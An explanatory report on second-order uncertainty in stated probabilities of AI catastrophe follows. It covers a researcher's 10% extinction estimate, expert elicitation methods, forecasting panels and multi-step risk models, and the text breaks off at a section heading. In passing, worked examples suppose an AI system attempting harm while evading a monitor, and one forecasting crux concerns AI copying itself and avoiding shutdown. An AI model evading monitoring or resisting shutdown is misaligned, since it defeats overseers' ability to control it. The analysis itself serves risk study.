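# Uncertainty about stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and failure

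## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe leaves out

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often put a number on the chance that it ends in disaster. Some numbers concern a single product, such as the chance that a system fails in use. Others concern all of humanity, and one of those made headlines in the United States and Britain in September 2026. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values, at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the speed at which AI companies are pursuing self-improving systems. Maxwell (2026) printed the whole post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

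Hubinger's one stated reason for the number in the post is that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger does not explain why the lack of a plan implies a figure above 10% rather than one of 3%, how firmly Hubinger holds the figure, or what discovery would change it. The figure also covers a wide range, since 11% and 90% both satisfy ">10%".

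Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed the time span Hubinger had specified, restating the claim as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which cuts the decade to about four years. A steady 10% per decade, starting in 2026, adds up to about 54% by 2100, so it is a much larger risk than 10% per century. Estimates can also cover different events. Hubinger's figure covers extinction only, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, among them irreversible collapse of civilization, permanent disempowerment of humanity, and extinction, which may overlap and need not come in a fixed order. Insiders call estimates of this kind of risk p(doom), and Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some of them count collapse or loss of control as doom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,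 has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", which may not be the same event as Hubinger's.

Critics of the post objected to its giving a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title implies expertise and evidence, when the figure comes from judgment and nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

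The critics are right about the evidence, but dropping the number makes a warning harder to interpret and act on. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke that same week of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take that to mean 2% and another 40%, and neither could weigh it against the cost of a precaution. Gold acknowledges that probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs. The stronger objection is that a 10% estimate based on a hunch looks the same as one based on a long record, although the two call for different behavior.

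### Kinds of uncertainty

The 10% is a *first-order probability*, the stated chance that the event happens. *Second-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether that probability, or the reasoning that produced it, is right. Uncertainty also differs by source. Uncertainty about how a fair die will land is *aleatory*, meaning it comes from chance variation in the world, while uncertainty about whether the die is loaded is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge, and someone could reduce it by weighing the die or rolling it many times.

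Nuclear engineers have used these terms for decades. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the chains of events that could lead to an accident and calculate the probability of each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its guidance that the assessment itself describes aleatory uncertainty, the randomness of the events in the model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from how the analysts built the model, and the NRC divides it into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

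Two invented cases will make these concrete here and in every later section. In *the 1-in-10,000 case*, a developer states that its AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a severe incident. In *the 10% case*, a researcher states a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. They differ in how much room they leave for error. A one-in-a-hundred doubt about the reasoning is a hundred times as large as the developer's number and only a tenth of the researcher's. The 10% can rise at most tenfold before it reaches certainty, while the 1 in 10,000 can rise ten-thousandfold. (The formula for such doubts comes in a later section.)

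The developer might have reached its figure by multiplying how often the system attempts something harmful by how often a monitoring program misses the attempt. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the values of those inputs, taking the structure of the model as given. For example, the monitor might miss one attempt in 50 rather than one in 100. *Model misspecification* means that the model's structure or assumptions differ from reality in a way that matters for the answer. For instance, the calculation might use the monitor's average miss rate when the system's harmful attempts are the ones the monitor is worst at spotting. *Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about whether the analysis lists every route to the bad outcome. The developer's calculation leaves out the possibility that an outsider steals the system and runs it without a monitor. A draft of the NRC guidance includes in this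 category both phenomena that nobody has recognized and known factors that analysts have no agreed method for handling.

Economists make a similar distinction. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), following a scheme by Hansen and Marinacci, separates three situations. Under *risk*, the decision maker has one fully specified probability model. Under *ambiguity*, the decision maker has a set of models and trusts that one is correct, but does not know which. Under *misspecification*, the truth may lie outside the set. Doubt about the monitor's miss rate is ambiguity, because the developer can specify the full set of candidate values, from 0 to 1. The thief is harder to deal with, because a range of values for the miss rate does not account for a route that bypasses the monitor.

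### One bet on one event

There is a reasonable argument that asking for a second number to cover these omissions, a probability that the first number is right, would add nothing.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sets it out with a coin. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, imagines a coin minted in the basement of a dishonest gambler. Someone might give an 80% chance to the coin being fair, 10% to its landing heads with probability 0.6, and 10% to its landing heads with probability 0.4. The chance of heads on the next toss is then

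0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5,

which is the same as for an ordinary coin from someone's pocket. A person who has to bet on one toss, and can learn nothing more beforehand, should bet as though the coin were fair. The philosopher Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) states the general principle: the first-order probability must equal the expectation, or mean, of the second-order distribution. Anyone can therefore average a spread of possible probabilities into one number, and for one bet on one event nothing is lost. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, goes further and argues that the distinction between ambiguity and risk is a matter of perception, which decision theory itself can do without.

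In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any position on the risk. But he still calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation uses only the size of the cut and the number of people alive, so the result is the same however uncertain he is about the starting probability.

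It is also philosophically difficult to say what a second-order probability is a probability *of*. As Pearl notes, nobody can check whether "10%" was true, because once the event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is one or zero. The decision analyst Ronald Howard addresses this in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988) by defining a "definitive number", the number a person would adopt as the probability on learning it. For a coin, it could be the long-run share of heads. Second-order uncertainty is then ordinary uncertainty about this unknown number.

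Howard also warns that the right figure for a single event is the mean of the distribution, not the median that people sometimes suggest. This matters for the developer in the 1-in-10,000 case. Suppose the developer thinks the yearly rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and publishes the middle value. The mean is about 1 in 2,700, because the highest rate dominates the average. Even for one system in one year, the published number is too low by a factor of nearly four. The argument that a second number adds nothing therefore holds only if the stated probability is already the mean, and readers can't tell whether it is from a bare "1 in 10,000".

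### Two estimates of 10% that behave differently

Suppose the mean is right, and there is more than one event or some chance to learn. The Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown rate between 0 and 1, shows what changes. Its two settings act like counts of past failures and successes. Beta(1,9) carries about as much information as one failure and nine successes, and Beta(100,900) about as much as 100 failures and 900 successes. Both have a mean of 10%, because the mean is the first setting divided by the sum of the two. Each new failure adds 1 to the first setting, and each new success adds 1 to the second.

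| | Beta(1,9) | Beta(100,900) | Rate known to be 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in the next trial | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Middle 90% of possible rates | 0.6% to 28% | 8.5% to 11.6% | 10% only |
| Same chance after one failure in one trial | 18.2% | 10.1% | 10% |
| Same chance after ten trials without failure | 5.0% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Chance that ten systems sharing the rate all fail | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 6.8 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

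One failure raises the first estimate from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18.2%, and the second from 100/1,000 to 101/1,001, or 10.1%. In both cases, the new probability equals the old mean plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the old mean, so an estimate with no variance would not change. Howard makes the same point about coins. Unless a person is absolutely sure that a coin is fair, seeing a head must raise the probability of another head. He also gives a nuclear example in which the failure of one plant, in a group with a low probability of failure, significantly raises the probability that a second plant will fail. Similarly, after a single severe incident in one year of operation, the estimate of the developer with three equally likely rates should go from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 1,100.

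The last row of the table concerns correlated failures. If the rate is known to be 10% and the ten systems fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 10 billion. If the systems share one unknown rate, the calculation has to average the tenth power of the rate over the whole distribution. For Beta(1,9) this gives

(1 × 2 × … × 10) / (10 × 11 × … × 19) = 1/92,378,

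which is more than 100,000 times as likely. High rates are improbable under Beta(1,9), but they account for nearly all of the chance of a clean sweep. The expected number of failures is one in every column, and the chance of no failure at all is actually higher under Beta(1,9), 47% against 35%. A shared unknown rate makes quiet years and disastrous ones both more common. Anyone who runs ten copies of one AI model, and multiplies the copies' failure rates together, is in effect claiming to know the rate exactly.

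Even the 1 in 92,000 figure depends on the assumptions that one fixed failure rate exists and that, given that rate, each system fails independently of the others. If a single input could defeat every copy at once, the second assumption would be false, and the true chance of ten failures could be close to the chance of one. Neither Beta distribution allows for such shared failures. This misspecification would not be fixed by using a wider distribution over the same rate.

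The 10% case raises a different problem, because nobody could update on human extinction after it happened, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Pearl's account fits this case. He equates being unsure of a probability with being aware of open questions whose answers are in real doubt and would change it a lot. One researcher might reach 10% by giving even odds to two possibilities: known methods can control very capable AI, which leaves a 1% risk, or they cannot, which leaves a 19% risk. Another might think the methods make no difference and say 10% either way. Both would publish the same number today, but a decisive experiment on those methods would move the first researcher to 1% or 19% and leave the second at 10%.

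Pearl borrows a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a specialist's clinic with a 10% chance of stomach cancer, judging only by how common the disease is among people referred there. The specialist would hesitate to act on that figure. After many questions the chance may still be 10%, but an endoscopy may now be reasonable because further questions would hardly change it. Pearl points out that if the patient refuses to answer any questions, the specialist also expects no further change, yet the 10% is no firmer than before. The doubt comes from what might be wrong with the patient, whether or not the specialist can ask about it. By the same reasoning, a forecast of catastrophe does not become firmer merely because no good evidence is expected before the event. This complicates reporting firmness as *resilience*, meaning how little one expects a probability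 to move when new evidence arrives.

Second-order uncertainty also sets the price worth paying for research. Take a company that would lose $100 million in an incident and could rule the incident out with a $12 million safeguard. At 10% the expected loss is $10 million, so on cost alone the company goes without the safeguard, whichever distribution lies behind the number. Before deciding, though, it could pay for a study that reveals the true rate. Under Beta(1,9) there is a 32% chance that the rate turns out to be above 12%, where the safeguard pays for itself, and the study is worth up to $2.8 million. Under Beta(100,900) that chance is about 2% and the study is worth roughly $10,000. (Howard proves a ceiling on such sums: knowing the rate can never be worth more than knowing whether the incident will happen, which here would be worth $8.8 million under either distribution.)

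Combining estimates also requires knowing how much evidence supports each one. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 2%, based on separate bodies of evidence. The plain average is 6%. If the 10% estimate has the weight of ten trials and the 2% estimate has the weight of a thousand, adding the counts gives 2.1%. If the weights are reversed, the result is 9.9%. A reader can't tell which result is right from the two percentages alone. If the forecasters instead relied on overlapping evidence, adding the counts would overstate how much evidence there is.

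Forecasts about AI may agree because they rely on the same information. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI language models about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When an earlier survey asked AI researchers the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk warns against treating the models' answers as 241 separate judgments, which would make 10% look very firm, because the models probably echo the same training data, including published polls of experts. Each model also gave a 90% interval around its own estimate. At the highest reasoning setting, the upper end of that interval averaged 2.7 percentage points higher than at the medium setting, while the estimate itself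 barely changed.

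## Asking experts for a probability and for their doubt about it

Kauk could report a 90% interval for every language model because the prompt requested one. People who publish a p(doom) are rarely asked for an interval. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments, which engineers and doctors use when there are too few past records to calculate a number. The organizer fixes the event and the date, chooses the experts, asks each one for a probability and a range, scores them on questions with known answers, and combines the results. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, each of these choices can change the final figure a great deal.

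### Fixing the event and the date

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two estimates higher than Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, provided there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three figures aren't directly comparable. Irving's could cover any period, and a 50% risk spread over a thousand years is a far smaller yearly risk than 10% in a decade. Someone who accepts Williams's figure, but sees only a 20% chance of there being no regulation or slowdown and no risk otherwise, would put the overall risk at 14%.

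The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, uses more precise questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The organizers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one directly by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, and the catastrophe a 1% to 5% chance by then, depending on how fast AI advances.

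A Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, defines "catastrophic" more broadly than LEAP does. According to MIT Sloan, the study ran three rounds in late 2025 and used a five-year horizon, which the researchers thought was near enough for grounded answers and far enough to catch emerging risks. The experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody acts to reduce them. The study counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A purely financial disaster would therefore qualify, whereas the LEAP definition requires roughly 800 million deaths. One panelist, quoted by PPC Land, objected to the wording with a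 smaller example: if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million, even if everyone else benefited.

Organizers can also misread their own question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario when surveyed in 2030. An expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen, but expected 23% of colleagues to think it had, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording after outside readers pointed out the error.

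The developer in the 1-in-10,000 case also has to specify what the figure applies to. If it applies to each copy of the system and 10,000 copies are running, the developer should expect about one severe incident a year, but if it applies to all the copies together, the developer should expect about one every 10,000 years. In the 10% case, the researcher needs to say whether "catastrophe" includes a permanent loss of human control that kills nobody.

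### Choosing the experts

Murphy and colleagues listed eligible computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists before inviting them, so they could compare respondents with invitees. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to match the invitees barely changed the results, which suggests that imbalances in the traits the organizers measured had little effect. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group, such as worried economists accepting the invitation more often than unworried ones.

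A self-selected audience can give very different answers from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, their median probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers answering a nearly identical question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The paper lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the gap, along with the two years between the surveys, the event survey's use of bands instead of a blank to fill in, and its added note that AI development would be "unimpeded". Because all of these changed at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

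The Harvard survey also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among 89 people who answered both before and after the talk and discussion, the median afterward was 70%. It had risen by about 20 points in one event, so it was not very resilient to begin with, whatever confidence people had stated.

### Asking for the number and the range

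Even specialists struggle to turn what they know into a probability. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on cancer of the oesophagus in the Netherlands. When the doctors had to mark several probabilities on a single line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks to look neat. The organizers then asked them to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics, but the disease is rare there and the doctors could hardly imagine so many. Lotteries, in which the expert compares a bet on the event with a bet on a known chance and the organizer adjusts the known chance until the expert has no preference, worked no better. The doctors found the imagined bets hard to conceive, and there were thousands of probabilities to assess. Both methods suit human extinction even less, because there is no group of 100 civilizations to picture and nobody could collect on a bet that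 extinction will happen.

People can give very different probabilities when asked for "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organizers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

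This experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show which one affected the answers. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed keeping "1 in X" and replacing the lightning example with more common events, such as a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. An institute employee replied that experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and would probably shift less than the public. Another reader answered that even a shift of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the published estimates. Until somebody runs the test on experts, there is no good way to know how much of a 10% estimate is due to the percentage format.

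A respondent who thinks in whole percentages cannot express a very small risk such as 1 in 10,000, because the nearest choices are 0% and 1%, and 1% is a hundred times too high. The "1 in X" format can express such risks, but *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may judge by the size of X and take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. An easy precaution is to ask for both formats and show the expert any mismatch before accepting an answer.

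The organizer must then ask how uncertain the expert is about the stated probability. This is fairly simple for the 1-in-10,000 case, because the expert can imagine a million identical systems running for a year and give 5th and 95th percentiles for the number that cause a severe incident. The 10% case has no such count, so an expert asked to "give a 90% interval for your 10%" has to guess what the interval is supposed to contain.

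Conditional questions are easier to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute used them in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 project that looked for *cruxes*, meaning near-term events that would shift a person's estimate the most. It illustrates a useful crux with a worried participant who puts an AI catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates average out to the present one:

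0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A skeptic who gives a probability of 1% might raise it to 3.37% if a different event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it did not. Each answer shows how firmly the person holds the estimate, without anyone having to state a probability of a probability.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed a well-known method for testing experts' ranges and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In this method, called the *classical model*, the organizer asks *seed questions* about quantities whose true values the experts don't know but the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the scale into four bins. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated expert, the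 true value falls in the lowest bin 5% of the time, in each middle bin 45% of the time, and in the highest bin 5% of the time. Over 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The organizer measures how far an expert's record is from the ideal with

D = Σ s × ln(s / p),

where s is the share of true values that landed in a bin, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bins. Take an expert with 5 true values in each bin. Each s is 0.25, which gives D = 0.51. With N seed questions, 2 × N × D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert really is well calibrated. Here it equals 20.4. The *calibration score* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, and for 20.4 that is about 1 in 7,000.

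An expert could earn a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an *information score*. It uses a similar formula, the sum of p × ln(p / r), where r is the share of the plausible scale that each of the expert's bins covers. Narrow ranges score high. The organizer multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to any expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and rescales the remaining products to add up to 100%. The table shows three invented experts, with a cutoff of 0.05 and, for simplicity, ranges of the same width on every question.

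| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 2, 7, 8, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| True values inside the 90% interval | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles on a scale of 0 to 100 | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 47% | 53% | 0% |

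Expert B gets slightly more weight than A despite a worse hit rate, because B's narrower ranges are more informative and 15 hits out of 20 could be bad luck. Expert C's ranges are the narrowest, but C's calibration score is so low that C would have received less than 0.1% of the weight even without a cutoff.

Suppose the three experts then estimate the yearly risk in the 1-in-10,000 case, and the means of their distributions are 1 in 2,000 for A, 1 in 10,000 for B and 1 in 100,000 for C. The performance-weighted mean is about 1 in 3,500, the equally weighted mean is about 1 in 4,900, and the middle answer is 1 in 10,000. A company could publish any of these as "the experts' estimate".

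Expert C's hit rate is not unusual. In many studies, experts' 90% intervals have contained the truth much less than 90% of the time, often only about half the time. An organizer who skips the seed questions should therefore expect the ranges to be too narrow.

For AI catastrophe, it is hard to find seed questions that resemble the real one. LEAP panelists can win prizes for accurately forecasting things like benchmark scores and electricity use, but that skill may not carry over to forecasting the fate of humanity in 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Accuracy scores may also fail to separate people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term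 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two main groups in its 2022 tournament were similarly accurate overall, which gives little reason to weight one above the other.

### What panels have said about AI catastrophe

That tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts in fields related to existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives both for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The median expert ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was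 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold gap.

Four months of argument hardly narrowed these differences. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the danger of being proved wrong is remote. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

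There are also more ordinary explanations. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement recalled losing motivation after waiting a week or more for replies in written threads. Readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert median may therefore represent only specialists who are willing to spend months debating existential risk.

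The *Roots of Disagreement* project gave skeptics and concerned experts a better chance to persuade each other. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts talked by video and in writing. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organizers defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion. The skeptics' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk, not the arguments in the project.

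Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Different expectations about the near term also explain little. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned.

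The two groups differed far more about timing. When the organizers extended the horizon to a thousand years and counted other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the skeptics' median probability rose to 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the concerned group around 2045. Much of the 170-fold disagreement about this century therefore came from the date and outcomes the question specified. The rest seems to come from starting points that are hard to test. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

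Wave 9 of LEAP has more recent figures from a broader group of experts. These are the median expert's probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rapid scenario raises the risk about fivefold, which fits the 2050 and 2100 columns, though the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Someone who shares the medians for 2100 and gives the two scenarios even odds should say 6% overall, or 4% if they give rapid progress a one-in-four chance. A headline of "experts say 10%" would leave out the assumption of rapid progress, which accounts for most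 of that figure.

In a much-quoted 2023 survey, now mainly of historical interest, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A minority with very high answers raised the mean, so a writer could accurately report the researchers' view as either 5% or 16%. The question had no end date. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This policy view doesn't translate into a probability, since someone at 1% might support a slowdown because the stakes are so high, while someone at 20% might oppose one as unworkable.

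### Combining answers without hiding the doubt

The two groups' final median estimates in *Roots of Disagreement*, 0.12% and 20%, average about 10%, which is not close to either median. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence. The odds here are 0.0012 and 0.25, and the square root of their product is 0.017, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. The plain average makes sense for a single bet if one of the groups is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean fits better if both groups are reading the same evidence with errors that are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. The two results differ sixfold, so anyone who publishes the 10% figure should say which method they used.

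Either method turns a sharp disagreement into one number. The spread between the experts' answers measures their disagreement, but it doesn't measure each expert's doubt, which shows in the range they give around their own answer. Ten experts could all say 10% and each admit that the right figure might be 1% or 40%. In another panel of ten, five could say 1% and five 19%, all without any doubt. Both panels average 10%, but only the second has any spread between its answers.

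When experts give full ranges for a quantity, an organizer can pool their distributions and separate the two components:

total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' means.

Across all the LEAP questions that allowed ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total uncertainty to each expert's own doubt and 51% to disagreement between experts. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and 53% of the variance came from experts' own doubt. Reporting only the differences between the experts' best guesses would have left out about half of the uncertainty. For yes-or-no events, each person gives LEAP a single probability and no range, so the catastrophe medians have no such breakdown.

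A confidence interval around a group's median is an even poorer measure of the forecasters' doubt. In the 2022 tournament, such intervals reflected only uncertainty about what the median member of a group would forecast. They narrow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasters, so quadrupling that number would roughly halve the interval without making any forecaster more certain.

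Kauk's 241 language models are an extreme case of agreement, and they show why a narrow spread of estimates can mislead. The standard deviation of their estimates was 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for those released on or after that date. The upper ends of their 90% intervals rose over the same period, so the newer models agreed more closely while reporting more doubt. Kauk suspects that the models echo published polls, which fits the finding that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Either a better understanding of AI or differences in training could explain that pattern.

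A short calculation shows how little such agreement may be worth. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation c, the average of all of them is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent judges. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives two. Even at 0.1 it gives fewer than ten. An error that all the judges share, such as a mistaken premise in the polls they learned from, remains in the average at full size however many judges the organizer adds.

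## Carrying uncertainty through a multi-step risk model

An analyst can split a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply, rather than estimate the overall chance directly. The developer in the 1-in-10,000 case might estimate a 1-in-100 chance each year of a severely harmful attempt and a 1-in-100 chance that the monitor misses it, without knowing either exactly.

*Monte Carlo sampling* estimates how uncertainty about each step affects the total risk. The analyst gives each step a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. A computer draws one value for each step at random, multiplies them, records the product, and repeats this thousands of times. The products approximate the distribution of the total risk, from which the analyst can read off a mean, a median and a range such as the middle 90%.

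Each probability in the chain has to be conditional on the steps before it. The monitor's 1 in 100, for example, is the chance that it misses an attempt, given that there is one. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent. But the analyst's errors may still be related, since someone who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about the next. The simulation has to allow for related errors separately.

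### Two uncertain factors

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The estimated probability of catastrophe depends on how the two probabilities are correlated.

| | Possible products | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01, 0.09, 0.09, 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both high or both low | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.41 | Anywhere from 0.01 to 0.81 |
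| One high, the other low | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The means follow from a general rule:

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Each factor here has a mean of 0.5, so the product of the means is 0.25. The covariance is zero if the factors are independent, 0.16 if they move together, and −0.16 if they move in opposite directions.

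With independent factors, an analyst could publish either the mean, 25%, or the median, 9%, as the central estimate. The median is lower because the product is high only when both factors are high. The mean is the right figure for a single bet on the catastrophe, for the reason Howard gave.

An analyst who assumes the factors are independent when they move together will report a mean of 25% instead of 41%. Running more draws doesn't correct this error, because the simulated mean converges on 25%. With 10,000 draws, it is typically already within about 0.3 percentage points of that figure.

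These choices matter more when the stated risk is small. Suppose the developer thinks each of its two inputs is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The median product is still 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 730 if the inputs are independent and about 1 in 300 if they move together. They might well move together, because a more capable system could be both more inclined to attempt harm and better at evading the monitor. The published 1 in 10,000 would then be more than 30 times too low. In the 10% case, the researcher might multiply one probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 by another that is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38. The mean is 10% if the two are independent and 17% if they move together.

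### How "Dissolving AI Risk" reached 1.6%

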